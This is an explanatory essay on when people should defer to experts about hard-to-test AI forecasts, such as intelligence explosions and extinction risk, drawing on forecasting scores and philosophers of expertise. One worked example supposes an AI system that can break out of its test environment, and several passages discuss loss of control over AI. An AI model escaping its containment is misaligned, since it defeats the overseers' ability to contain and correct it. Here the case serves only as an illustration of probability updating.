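# Deferring to scientific experts on hard-to-test forecasts about advanced AI

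## What deference is, and why some AI forecasts are hard to test

On 30 May 2023, a group of scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement about artificial intelligence (AI), the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. They declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI systems. Leaders of Meta had not signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

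Thirteen days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that scientists and experts had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity on a par with the risk of nuclear war" (*Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, 2023). He added that the world must take the warning seriously. The signatories had endorsed a weaker claim. Their sentence gives no probability or date, and it puts AI on a list of priorities without claiming that the dangers listed are equally large. The stronger wording resembles the headline of the press release, which placed the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, also object that Guterres presented a view as the shared judgment of experts when experts were deeply divided on it.

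At least five of the signatories, including Hinton and Bengio, returned to the subject in a much longer paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 authors also include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Olson (2026) reported on it for the news site Axios on 28 September 2026, in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The mechanism is a loop in which AI systems take over AI research and produce better systems, which then do more research.

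Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on r, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because research labour then grows faster than new ideas get harder to find, and fades if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues take central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from earlier work on three subfields of AI. At the average of those estimates, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months, and by then a year's worth of today's progress would take roughly five weeks. The calculation assumes full automation of AI research, no other bottleneck and a constant r. The estimates of r are also uncertain, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. For two of the three subfields, the interval includes values below 1, at which progress would fade.

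A reader outside the field cannot measure r, and the companies hold much of the data needed to estimate it better. The reader also cannot check whether AI might lead to extinction, which Chan and colleagues name as an extreme possible result of losing control over AI systems. What should such a reader believe, and how much should it matter who is making the claims?

### Deference, persuasion and obedience

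To defer is to believe something, or to shift one's belief towards it, because someone else believes it rather than because of their reasons. A reader who skips the argument about r and becomes more worried because Hinton and Bengio are worried has deferred. One who works through the argument and finds it sound has been persuaded, even if they opened the paper because of Hinton's name. If the experts changed their minds while the argument stayed the same, the first reader should become less worried, but the second need not.

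Obedience concerns what people do, not what they believe. An engineer may obey a rule to run AI agents only on a network cut off from the internet without deferring to anyone about the danger, which she thinks is imaginary. Her colleague may defer to Bengio, accepting on his word that the danger is real, and still do nothing about it.

Real cases mix persuasion and deference. Someone who follows every step of the r calculation still trusts the input numbers and the judgment that counts of published authors are a fair proxy for research labour. Persuasion also has limits in this field. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and generalist forecasters spent four months arguing about existential risks in a tournament with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither group materially changed the other's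 views.

Fisher and Severini grant that political leaders have apparently sound reasons to defer to the AI community, since regulation needs its cooperation and most of the public poorly understands the technology. But they doubt that technical knowledge extends to long-range forecasts. A forecast that AI will transform society also rests on assumptions about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead predictions about technology make sense, and whether innovation will keep accelerating. Expertise in training neural networks does not settle any of these. The objection leaves plenty of room for deference on narrower matters, such as what current systems can do, but readers still have to ask which part of a forecast the expert's knowledge covers.

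### Putting numbers on belief

A credence is a degree of belief, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. Odds express the same belief as the ratio of the probability that a claim is true to the probability that it is false, so a credence of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence by how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Updating on the evidence means multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio.

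Suppose a reader gives an intelligence explosion within ten years a credence of 10%, and then learns that a group of eminent researchers considers it likely. If she thinks they would be three times as likely to give this warning if the explosion were coming as if it were not, her odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, and her credence rises to 25%. With a likelihood ratio of 1.5 it would rise to only about 14%, and with a ratio of 10 to about 53%. The ratio is hard to estimate. For weather forecasters, she could look up how often rain followed a warning of rain, but there is no record of past intelligence explosions to use in the same way.

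In fields where outcomes become known, two tools help build a forecaster's track record. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A scoring rule is a formula that grades probability forecasts once the outcomes are known. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that an AI system will pass a named test by the end of the year, and one does.

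- The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Here it is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.
- The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Here it is ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22, and scores closer to zero are better.

If every system had failed the test, the same forecast would have received a Brier score of 0.64 and a logarithmic score of ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61. The rules differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then occurs gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which later successes cannot offset.

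### Five obstacles to a score

Both tools need outcomes, and a hard-to-test forecast is one that cannot be scored against what happened soon, or at all. A forecast may be hard to score for five separate reasons, which need different remedies.

**The date is far off.** In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that human and artificial intelligence would fuse in the mid-2040s, about forty years later. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini discuss both men. Adams's date has now passed, too late to help his contemporaries decide how much to trust him. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably final disaster, as a domain with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies".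 Such distant forecasts can still be tested in principle, but the results come too late for people who have to act now.

**The event happens once.** An intelligence explosion would be the first of its kind, and perhaps the last, so its outcome would be thin evidence about who forecasts well. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 60% chance and another gives it 20%. If it happens, the outcome favours the first by a likelihood ratio of only 3, and if it doesn't, it favours the second by a ratio of 2. If they had given the same probabilities for ten comparable events and six had occurred, the ratio would be about 46 to 1 in favour of the first. Past cases would also help the forecasters make their estimates, because most estimates of risk start from a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform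 policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that extinction from AI has no usable reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither is much help in judging whether humans could lose control of a superhuman machine. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that uniqueness comes in degrees. A country's exit from the eurozone had no precedent in 2015 either, yet the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock could treat it as another failed negotiation.

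**The event is rare.** Rare events can recur, but the wait between them is long. Two forecasters might put the yearly chance of an AI-assisted biological attack that kills a million people at 1% and 0.01%. Ten years without such an attack would favour the lower figure by a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1. It would take about 230 years without one to reach 10 to 1.

Narayanan and Kapoor also offer a thought experiment about tail risks, possible events of very low probability and very large harm. One forecaster always reports the true probability. Another does the same but never goes below 1%. With true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the first is better under the logarithmic score, and on the order of a trillion under the Brier score. The two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred,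 and only slightly on that one, so luck on all the other events hides the difference. The essay concludes that nobody could ever detect such overestimation, which is too strong, because the huge numbers come from mixing rare events with common ones. Suppose both forecasters instead predict the same thousand events, all with true probabilities spread evenly below 1%. The cautious forecaster would give each event a 1% chance, which implies that about ten will happen, but only about five will, and that is some evidence of overestimation. For AI catastrophes, however, there is no such set of events to test forecasts against.

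**If extinction happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.** This obstacle is specific to extinction, the subject of the 2023 statement. People can score the forecasts only if extinction doesn't happen, and in that case the lower forecast always scores better. A forecast of 0% earns a perfect Brier score of 0, while a forecast of 10% earns 0.01. A forecaster who denied a real danger would never be penalized for it. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a push in the opposite direction, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that happens, which makes it rational for an unsure forecaster to report the higher end of their range. That may hold for catastrophes that leave survivors, but after extinction no one would be left to impose the penalty.

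**A forecast may affect whether its prediction comes true.** Chan and colleagues want governments to consider limiting how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period. If governments adopt such limits and no intelligence explosion follows, we can't tell whether the warning helped prevent one or none was ever going to happen. A forecaster can partly avoid this problem by predicting what will happen if no government sets a limit, but that forecast can't be tested if a government does set one. Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Fisher and Severini observe that companies and states that believe human-level AI is inevitable have a strong motive to build it first, and their race could make the belief true.

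### Testability comes in degrees

By contrast, a forecast that some AI system will solve at least 90 of 100 named mathematics problems by the end of next year is easier to test. The date is close, forecasters make many similar predictions, and the event need not be rare. People will still be around to see the result, and publishing the forecast will probably do little to change it. After a few dozen such questions have been resolved, we can start to tell good forecasters from bad ones.

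Making a forecast easier to test can make it less relevant to policy. On the forecasting website Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96% chance of human-machine intelligence parity before 2040, but the question defines parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the 96% but deny that it means much for policy.

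Many forecasts about AI are harder to test than the exam question but easier to test than extinction. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI systems complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. These start from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured in human working time. That length first doubled about every seven months, and since 2024 it has doubled about every three. In the 21 months from the paper's release to the end of June 2028, it would grow 128-fold at the faster pace (seven doublings) or eightfold at the slower pace (three doublings). Readers will be able to see within two years which pace was more accurate.

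Forecasters will still need to agree on what to measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from October 2026, notes that there is no agreed way to measure the automation of AI research, and Chan and colleagues admit that a precise definition of an intelligence explosion is "tricky". Unlike the five obstacles, this vagueness can be fixed by writing better questions.

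It also helps to break a large forecast into steps, because some are easier to test than others. Chan and colleagues ask governments to consider making companies report how much of their research AI systems perform, and how they divide research spending between staff and computing power. With those figures, outsiders could estimate r far better, and might find it below 1 years before any explosion was due. No reporting rule could make the final step, from loss of control to extinction, as easy to test.

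## When it is rational to take an expert's word

Being unable to check whether AI might cause human extinction is less unusual than it seems. The philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) opens with a list of things he believes without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He could investigate any one of these beliefs, but he will not live long enough to investigate them all.

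### Why thinking for oneself can be less rational

Hardwig considers an expert A who has done the research and has good reasons to believe a claim p. A layperson B has not done the research, perhaps never could, and may not understand A's reasons, but has good reasons to think that A has good reasons. According to Hardwig, that is enough to make B's belief in p rational. If it weren't, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

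Hardwig also defends a stronger claim, that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. Kant made thinking for oneself a basic rule for avoiding error, but Hardwig calls this a romantic ideal. Anyone who followed it on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Laypeople may raise objections, but only people with the right training can judge them, so a layperson may have to accept that his objection fails even though it still looks sound to him.

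Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. It took about 50 person-years to build the equipment and about 50 more to collect the data. Five groups then took measurements from 300,000 events to isolate the 47 that mattered. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the results might require. Hardwig concludes that if anyone knows what the paper reports, then either people can know things without having the evidence, or the knower is the group as a whole.

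Oddly, he denies that B's reason counts as evidence for p, because the case for p gets no stronger when B finds out about A's research. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that experts depend on each other but rejects this part of the argument. Almassi's position seems better. A's opinion adds nothing for someone who has already seen all of A's data, but B can learn a great deal from it.

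Forecasts of AI catastrophe do not easily meet several of the conditions Hardwig attaches to his argument. He says that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. In the physics case, that evidence is 47 recorded events. Nobody has observed anything similar to human extinction, so the chain for those forecasts ends with arguments and extrapolations. Hardwig also expects experts to be more accurate than laypeople only where sustained inquiry is an effective way to settle the question. Fisher and Severini's doubt that technical knowledge extends to long-range forecasts is relevant to this condition.

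Hardwig thinks laypeople may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, argues in bad faith or gives in to pressure from colleagues. When the best experts disagree, he thinks a layperson must either suspend belief or settle on a view for reasons that are not rational. Neither option is much help to a government that has to decide now whether to limit AI development.

### What a warning is worth

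When experts are divided, a reader can respond less drastically by raising her credence in a claim only part of the way. How far she should raise it depends on the likelihood ratio of the expert's warning, which is how probable the warning would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false.

Suppose a reader thinks a particular AI catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening, or odds of 1 to 19. A careful expert would warn of it 95% of the time if it were coming and 5% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 95/5 = 19, so a warning raises the reader's odds to 19 to 19, or a 50% chance. If the warning came instead from a jumpy expert, who would give it 80% of the time if the catastrophe were coming and 40% of the time if it were not, the ratio would be only 2 and the reader's estimate would rise to about 9.5%, or odds of 2 to 19.

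False alarms account for nearly all of the difference. If the careful expert caught only 80% of real catastrophes but still raised few false alarms, a warning would raise the reader's probability of catastrophe to about 46%. If he caught the original 95% but had the jumpy expert's 40% false-alarm rate, a warning would raise it to only 11%.

She should also lower her credence if an expert studies the question and gives no warning. It should fall from 5% to about 0.3% if the careful expert gives none, or to about 1.7% if the jumpy expert gives none. If the careful expert warns and the jumpy expert does not, and they have worked independently, her credence should rise to 25%.

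Nobody can measure how often an expert making hard-to-test forecasts would catch a real catastrophe or raise a false alarm, because there are no past cases to count. A reader who cannot tell whether the expert is careful or jumpy could defend any probability from 9.5% to 50%. She needs indirect evidence about the expert to narrow that range.

### Five kinds of evidence about experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other when she has no opinions in their field that she can rely on. He thinks her trust need not be blind, because she may have reasons to think one expert is better placed to know even if she lacks the experts' own reasons. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use but does not claim that the list is complete.

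A layperson can start with the experts' **arguments**. She can check some of the statements in them, but most will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only someone in the field can tell whether they are true. She can therefore rarely follow an argument to its conclusion, but she can still watch the debate. If one expert rebuts every piece of evidence the other offers and never gets a rebuttal in return, that suggests the first knows more. Goldman gives less weight to quick and polished answers, because coaching can produce them.

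Evidence of this kind is easy to find for AI catastrophe, because both sides publish and debate in public. But each side usually has an answer to the other, and the tournament described by Karger and colleagues ended with neither group persuaded. A novice also has to judge whether a reply answers the objection, and it may take an expert to notice that a plausible reply misses the point.

She can also look for **agreement from other experts**, but the number of names on a public statement can mislead. Goldman points out that a guru's devoted followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion. He argues that another expert's agreement is further evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle does not hold in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate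 assumption. If Goldman is right, laypeople benefit when experts make up their own minds. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, argues that intellectual independence is still the right ideal for experts, even if laypeople shouldn't always make up their own minds.

The next source of evidence is **credentials and ratings**, which Goldman treats as appraisals by other experts. They are plentiful in AI, but they show that someone has mastered the methods and facts the field considers fundamental, and no university tests people on whether humanity will lose control of AI. Hardwig observes that a novice who asks experts to rank each other only extends her reliance to more experts.

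**Interests and biases** are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may fund work on more promising drugs, which would explain part of the gap. But suppose that 38 in every 100 drugs in both groups deserved an unfavourable conclusion. Then at least 33 of those 38 did not get one in the company-funded reports. A favourable company-funded report would be at most 1.15 times as likely for a good drug as for a bad one, which makes it almost worthless as evidence that the drug is good.

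The heads of AI companies have a stake in what the public believes about AI, but it is hard to say whether that leads them to overstate or understate the risk. Warning of extinction makes their product sound powerful and also invites regulation. Commercial interest alone cannot explain who signed the 2023 extinction statement, since the heads of three rival companies signed it and Meta's leaders did not. Independent researchers have interests too. Goldman warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its findings to attract funding, and a novice will struggle to detect a bias that all the experts share.

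Goldman thinks that **track records** may be the best evidence of expertise. A novice can use them because claims that only experts can assess now can later become checkable by anyone. In 2000 an ordinary person could not tell whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a novice can infer that the person has special knowledge without acquiring it herself. This evidence is missing for forecasts of AI catastrophe.

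The lack of a verified track record also weakens the evidence from experts' credentials and agreement. In Goldman's account, novices first verify a few experts by their results, and can then extend some trust to the people those experts trained or vouched for. If nobody has a verified record of predicting AI catastrophes, novices can't take that first step, however many experts recommend one another.

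### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Once you accept someone as an authority, you still have to decide what to do with your own reasons. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) defends preemption, the view that an authority's belief should replace your own reasons, not be added to them. On one of her two tests, it is right to treat someone as an authority if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself. You don't have to forget your own reasons, but you stop counting them, just as you might stop at a red light because the law requires it, without considering how much of a hurry you are in.

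The main argument for preemption comes from the political philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose an expert answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a reader would answer 70 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 34 questions. The expert will be right on 27 of these and the reader on 7. If she always follows the expert, she gets 90 right. If she weighs her own view against the expert's and goes with her own in half the disagreements, with no special insight into which half, she gets only 80. On this argument, any compromise makes her less accurate.

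Zagzebski adds a comparison with experiments in which subjects guess whether a red or a green light will flash next. When green comes up 75% of the time, rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green 75% of the time and red 25%, so they are right only 62.5% of the time.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, rejects both the argument and the conclusion. Following an expert every time doesn't require preemption, because a reader might count all her reasons and find that the expert's word outweighs them each time. She might also do better than the expert by overruling him selectively. In the example above, if she overrules him only on two questions where she is certain he is wrong, and is right about both, she gets 92. She gains whenever she is right in more than half of the cases where she overrules him. Raz's argument depends on the assumption that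 she can't pick out those cases.

Preemption is weakest when an authority goes badly wrong. Lackey imagines a churchgoer whose pastor, his accepted authority on morals, tells him that women are morally inferior to men. If the pastor's word replaces everything else the churchgoer knows about men and women, he has no grounds left for seeing that the claim is outrageous. Zagzebski replies with the example of a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. The patient trusts his belief that the dose is too high more than his judgment that the doctor is a good guide, so he stops treating the doctor as an authority. Lackey answers that the patient has weighed the doctor's word against his own evidence, which preemption rules out. She also thinks that many people in closed communities never notice anything wrong, and that preemption would count them as rational. Preemption also can't tell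 someone what to believe when two authorities contradict each other, as they usually do about AI catastrophe.

Preemption raises a separate difficulty for people who already understand the subject. Christoph Jäger objects in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) that it gives problematic results. One version of the worry is that a person who holds a belief for good reasons would have to stop relying on those reasons and rely on an authority's bare opinion.

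On Lackey's alternative, a form of the total-evidence view, experts are advisors whose testimony we weigh with all our other evidence. Jurors treat expert witnesses this way, especially when the prosecution and the defence each bring one. An advisor also has to be able to explain her advice. Lackey describes a cancer specialist who hasn't seen a patient's test results but tells him he has pancreatic cancer, relying on a competent colleague's word. The diagnosis is correct, and she may well know that it is, but she cannot answer the patient's questions. By that standard, a scientist who signs a one-sentence warning is a better advisor if she can describe how today's AI systems might lead to disaster than if she can only point to the other signatures.

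A layperson who weighs an expert's opinion must rely on her own judgment, which was in doubt in the first place. Lackey gives an example that counts against her own view. Someone who is bad at recognising sexist remarks would do better to take the word of a colleague who is excellent at it. If he weighs her opinion against his own impressions, the prejudices that misled him before may mislead him again. Lackey's other standards for judging advisors, such as clarity, patience and open-mindedness, do not solve this problem. These qualities are easier to see than accuracy, but a clear and patient expert can be wrong about the future, and Goldman warned against being swayed by polish.

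The two sides are closer in practice than their definitions suggest. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a narrower form of preemption that allows disagreement with authorities in a limited range of cases. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, reviews the debate in order to ask when people should rely on the output of AI systems, and sides with total evidence. But his rule is to defer by default. The user should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

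- The question lies outside the system's validated field.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

In an ordinary case with none of these warning signs, Lange's user and a follower of Zagzebski would believe the same thing.

Lange wrote the rule for machines, but it also makes sense for human forecasters. A forecast of extinction from AI lies outside anyone's validated field, and well-qualified people disagree about it, so at least two of the four conditions apply. The argument for preemption also doesn't hold here, because it assumes the reader knows that the expert is right more often than she is, and nobody has shown that of anyone on this question. The reader therefore has to weigh the experts' opinions alongside her own judgment, and she should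 remember that her judgment has no better record than theirs.

### Experts who doubt themselves

The careful and jumpy experts gave a simple warning, but real experts often state a probability. If a weather app gives a 70% chance of rain, most people sensibly believe that rain is 70% likely. Adopting an expert's probability as your own follows what philosophers call a reflection principle. This principle is problematic when experts are unsure of their own reliability.

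Suppose Alice's rule is to adopt all the credences of whoever is the best judge of AI risk, who is either Bob or Carol. Bob gives an 80% chance that he is the best judge and a 20% chance that Carol is. On the assumption that Bob is the best judge, Alice must be 100% sure that he is. But under her rule, she must also adopt Bob's 80% credence that he is. She can't be both 100% and 80% sure of the same thing, so the rule contradicts the laws of probability.

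The problem also affects Bob's views about AI. Suppose he would put the risk of a catastrophe at 35% if he were sure of his own judgment, and Carol puts it at 10%. Allowing for a 20% chance that Carol is the better judge, he arrives at 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 10% = 30%. If Alice learns that Bob is the best judge, and has no other information, she should settle on 35%, because she has resolved the doubt that lowered his estimate.

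Kevin Dorst, Ben Levinstein, Bernhard Salow and their co-authors replace the rule with a weaker principle, which they call Total Trust. It does not require Alice's estimate to match the expert's exactly. If she learns that the expert's estimate of something is at least some threshold, her own should be at least that high, and the same holds for "at most".

When there are finitely many possibilities, it can be proved that Alice totally trusts an expert exactly when she would use the expert's probabilities instead of her own in every decision, while keeping her own goals. This is also equivalent to her expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as hers under every strictly proper scoring rule. Such rules, including the Brier score, give forecasters their best expected score only when they report what they really believe.

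A person can trust an expert without copying his estimate. Suppose Alice thinks a new AI system is equally likely to be able or unable to break out of its test environment. She knows that an engineer will give a 90% chance that it can if it can, and a 20% chance if it can't. If he says 90%, she should become certain that it can, because he would otherwise have said 20%, so copying his 90% would waste information. But before hearing him, she would still be right to prefer his estimates to her own. His expected Brier score, where lower is better, is (0.01 + 0.04)/2 = 0.025, while she would score 0.25 by staying at 50%.

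An expert who admits that colleagues may have better judgment doesn't deserve less trust for saying so. If she has reasoned well, her stated probability already includes that doubt, and a reader who discounts it further counts the doubt twice. Trusting someone's probabilities is different from letting that person decide. The head of an AI company may have a better idea than the public of what the next system will be able to do, but still have different goals in deciding whether to release it.

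Trust of this kind can be limited to particular questions. Alice might adopt an engineer's probability that a system will pass a test next month, but keep her own probability that AI will cause human extinction. To defer on extinction too, she would have to expect the engineer to be more accurate than she is about it, and she has no scores on which to base that expectation.

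## Whether trust in science works like religious authority

People trust scientists on many questions without checking their track records, and some critics conclude that science has become a new kind of church. The comparison mixes three claims. The first is that people hold scientific beliefs as their ancestors held religious ones, on authority and without examining them. The second is that scientists now have the social position that clergy once had. The third is that AI forecasters' predictions resemble old prophecies of the end of the world. Each claim can be true without the others, and none of them settles whether a forecast is correct. For example, an eclipse prediction can be accurate even if a student accepts it only on a teacher's authority.

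### Feyerabend's case against scientific authority

The philosopher of science Paul Feyerabend argued for the claims about believers and scientists in a talk at the University of Sussex in November 1974, which he published the next year as *How to Defend Society against Science*. By his own account, he first called science a religion to help sell a book and looked for reasons afterwards. He expanded the argument in *Science in a Free Society* (1978).

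In the seventeenth century, science freed people from a church that tolerated no rivals, but in his view any strong rival could have done the same. Nothing in science guarantees that it will keep liberating people, and once its opponents are gone it can become dogma, as he thought Marxism had.

He offers three observations to show that this has happened. Schools teach young children scientific facts the way they taught religious facts a century earlier. Parents may choose a religion for a six-year-old, or none, but they can't have the child taught magic instead of physics. Adults treat scientists' judgement with the reverence they once gave to bishops and cardinals. Society accepts Copernicus because scientists do, and the public never examined the question or voted on it. Scientific heretics are hardly ever killed now, but they still face the harshest penalties that a fairly tolerant civilisation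 imposes.

A defender of science will say that schools teach children that the earth goes round the sun because it is true. Feyerabend's general answer is that truth is one of several things people value, and a society may prefer freedom when it conflicts with truth. He also argues, more specifically, that science could deserve its special position if it had found the correct method and had the results to prove it, but he denies that it has either.

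Feyerabend considers and rejects several accounts of scientific method. Scientists can't derive theories from facts, because no theory follows logically from a set of facts. Karl Popper wanted scientists to discard theories that the facts contradict, but Feyerabend replies that every moderately interesting theory conflicts with some accepted observation, so the rule would abolish science. Imre Lakatos proposed judging a whole research programme by whether it keeps producing new predictions. But Lakatos also let scientists stay with a failing programme in case it recovered, and Feyerabend objects that a standard that permits every choice gives no guidance.

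Feyerabend argues that success would favour science only if nothing else had produced results and science had produced its own without help. He says that Copernicus took his main idea from the Pythagorean Philolaus, and that medicine learned from midwives and witches. He also says that Chinese science advanced when the communists overruled the experts and put traditional medicine back into universities and hospitals. He concludes that the state should be as separate from science as it is from the church. Scientists could advise on public projects, but elected bodies made up mainly of laypeople would decide.

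His observations about schools and reverence are hard to dismiss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made a related complaint in a 2007 essay, *Science as Attire*, though he was defending science. He described people who sneer at creationists but don't know what the theory of evolution rules out. They wear science as a badge, and their belief doesn't narrow what they expect to see. Such a person is in much the same position as a churchgoer reciting a creed, except that somebody further along the chain of trust Hardwig described has done the measurements.

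Feyerabend's attack on science's method and results is weaker. Astronomers' tables predict eclipses correctly, even though philosophers may not agree on why astronomy works. Where Copernicus found his idea matters less than what later astronomers could do with it. Feyerabend also counts telepathy and telekinesis among the phenomena that science has neglected, so his standard for a result is low. In 1978 he argued that nobody knows whether other traditions could do better than science, so we must find out. To do that, we would have to compare, say, tribal remedies with a hospital's in a way that supporters of both could accept, and such a fair test is much of what people mean by science.

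A more modest argument survives these objections. Kidd (2016), in *What's So Great about Science?*, reads Feyerabend as calling for vigilance towards every kind of authority, because any of them can become complacent and dogmatic. Kidd traces the talk of tyranny and ideology to the Cold War, when both superpowers competed for prestige as scientific cultures. On his reading, Feyerabend's demand for scrutiny applies to democracy as much as to communism. The question in Kidd's title can then have good answers for one branch of science and poor answers for another.

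### Brown's four theses and his dilemma

Feyerabend's theory of the free society has few defenders, and Brown, in *Against Expertise*, does not try to save it. He thinks the argument about experts can stand without it, and he finds four theses in it, each more radical than the one before:

- Citizens can and should evaluate expert opinions for themselves.
- Citizens can and should supervise science.
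- Science is just another ideology or interest group.
- Science and the state should be separate.

The case for evaluating expert opinions draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that when opinions compete freely, people are more likely to find the true ones and to understand why they hold them. Feyerabend adds that people become mature citizens by taking part in decisions, and he would accept a lower success rate to achieve this. He also thinks laypeople are more capable than experts admit. Lawyers without scientific training regularly expose weak points in expert testimony.

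Elected committees of laypeople would do the supervising, for example by checking the safety of each nuclear reactor. Feyerabend thinks these committees are necessary because specialists rely on rumour outside their own narrow fields. He also argues that within those fields, progress in one direction blocks progress in others that citizens might care about more. Brown adds newer evidence, including the many findings in psychology and social science that other researchers could not reproduce.

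To support the thesis about interest groups, Brown cites the American philosopher John Dewey, who warned that a class of experts would develop private interests and private knowledge. The demand to separate science from the state seems to conflict with the demand to supervise it. Brown suggests that citizens could monitor science without controlling it, much as a government checks a religious charity that it pays to run a homeless shelter. Feyerabend added that people would first have to acquire the necessary maturity slowly, by taking part in citizens' initiatives. Brown considers this caveat crucial at a time when conspiracy theorists and industry campaigns against climate science find large audiences.

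Brown's own difficulty starts from the role of values in science. A scientist who claims more than the data strictly imply may be wrong, and the error may hurt people, so how much evidence she should require depends partly on how bad the error would be. She can't avoid that judgement by reporting a probability and leaving the decision to politicians, because choosing the probability also takes her beyond the data. Her values therefore shape advice that the public has no established way to influence.

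Brown sees two ways out, and both have drawbacks. In the first, which he calls epistemic anarchism, scientists stay free to study what they like but lose their special authority, and the public listens to them as it would to any interest group. Citizens would have to judge much more for themselves and would probably make more mistakes. The second is strong accountability, in which scientists keep their authority but must answer to the public for the questions they choose and the standards of proof they apply. That would require new institutions, which scientists might resist. Brown hopes for a middle way in which scientists, officials and citizens investigate policy problems together, but he calls his account of it a hasty sketch.

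AI companies currently choose their own research, and political leaders treat their executives and scientists as authorities on its dangers. This combination of autonomy and authority creates the dilemma. Brown quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who calls a science that has both "intolerable", because society has no recourse if that science violates its values. The reporting rules that Chan and colleagues want governments to consider would be a small step towards strong accountability. A private reader can't impose such rules, so for now she has to choose between trusting the companies' experts and judging their claims herself.

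### What 186 signatures were worth

Feyerabend's best example of scientists acting as clergy is *Objections to Astrology*, a statement in the September/October 1975 issue of *The Humanist* magazine. It had about a page of text, two explanatory articles and 186 signatures, 18 of them from Nobel Prize winners. Feyerabend asked why people with arguments would need so many signatures. When a BBC journalist asked some of the Nobel winners for an interview, they declined because they had never studied astrology. Feyerabend thought the statement compared badly with the *Malleus Maleficarum*, the fifteenth-century textbook on witchcraft, which at least described its opponents' views before rejecting them.

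Brown agrees that mainstream science contradicts some of the statement's claims, and that others are irrelevant. The astronomer Carl Sagan, a well-known critic of pseudoscience, also wrote to the magazine to object to the statement. Feyerabend's counter-evidence is less impressive. One of the articles had denied that astronomy supports any influence of the planets on human affairs. Feyerabend replied that planetary positions help to predict solar activity, which disturbs short-wave radio, and that oysters in a dark inland tank adjust their opening and closing to the local tides. Neither example would help an astrologer predict events in a client's life. But Feyerabend was objecting to people using their authority on a subject they hadn't studied, not defending astrology as most astrologers practise it.

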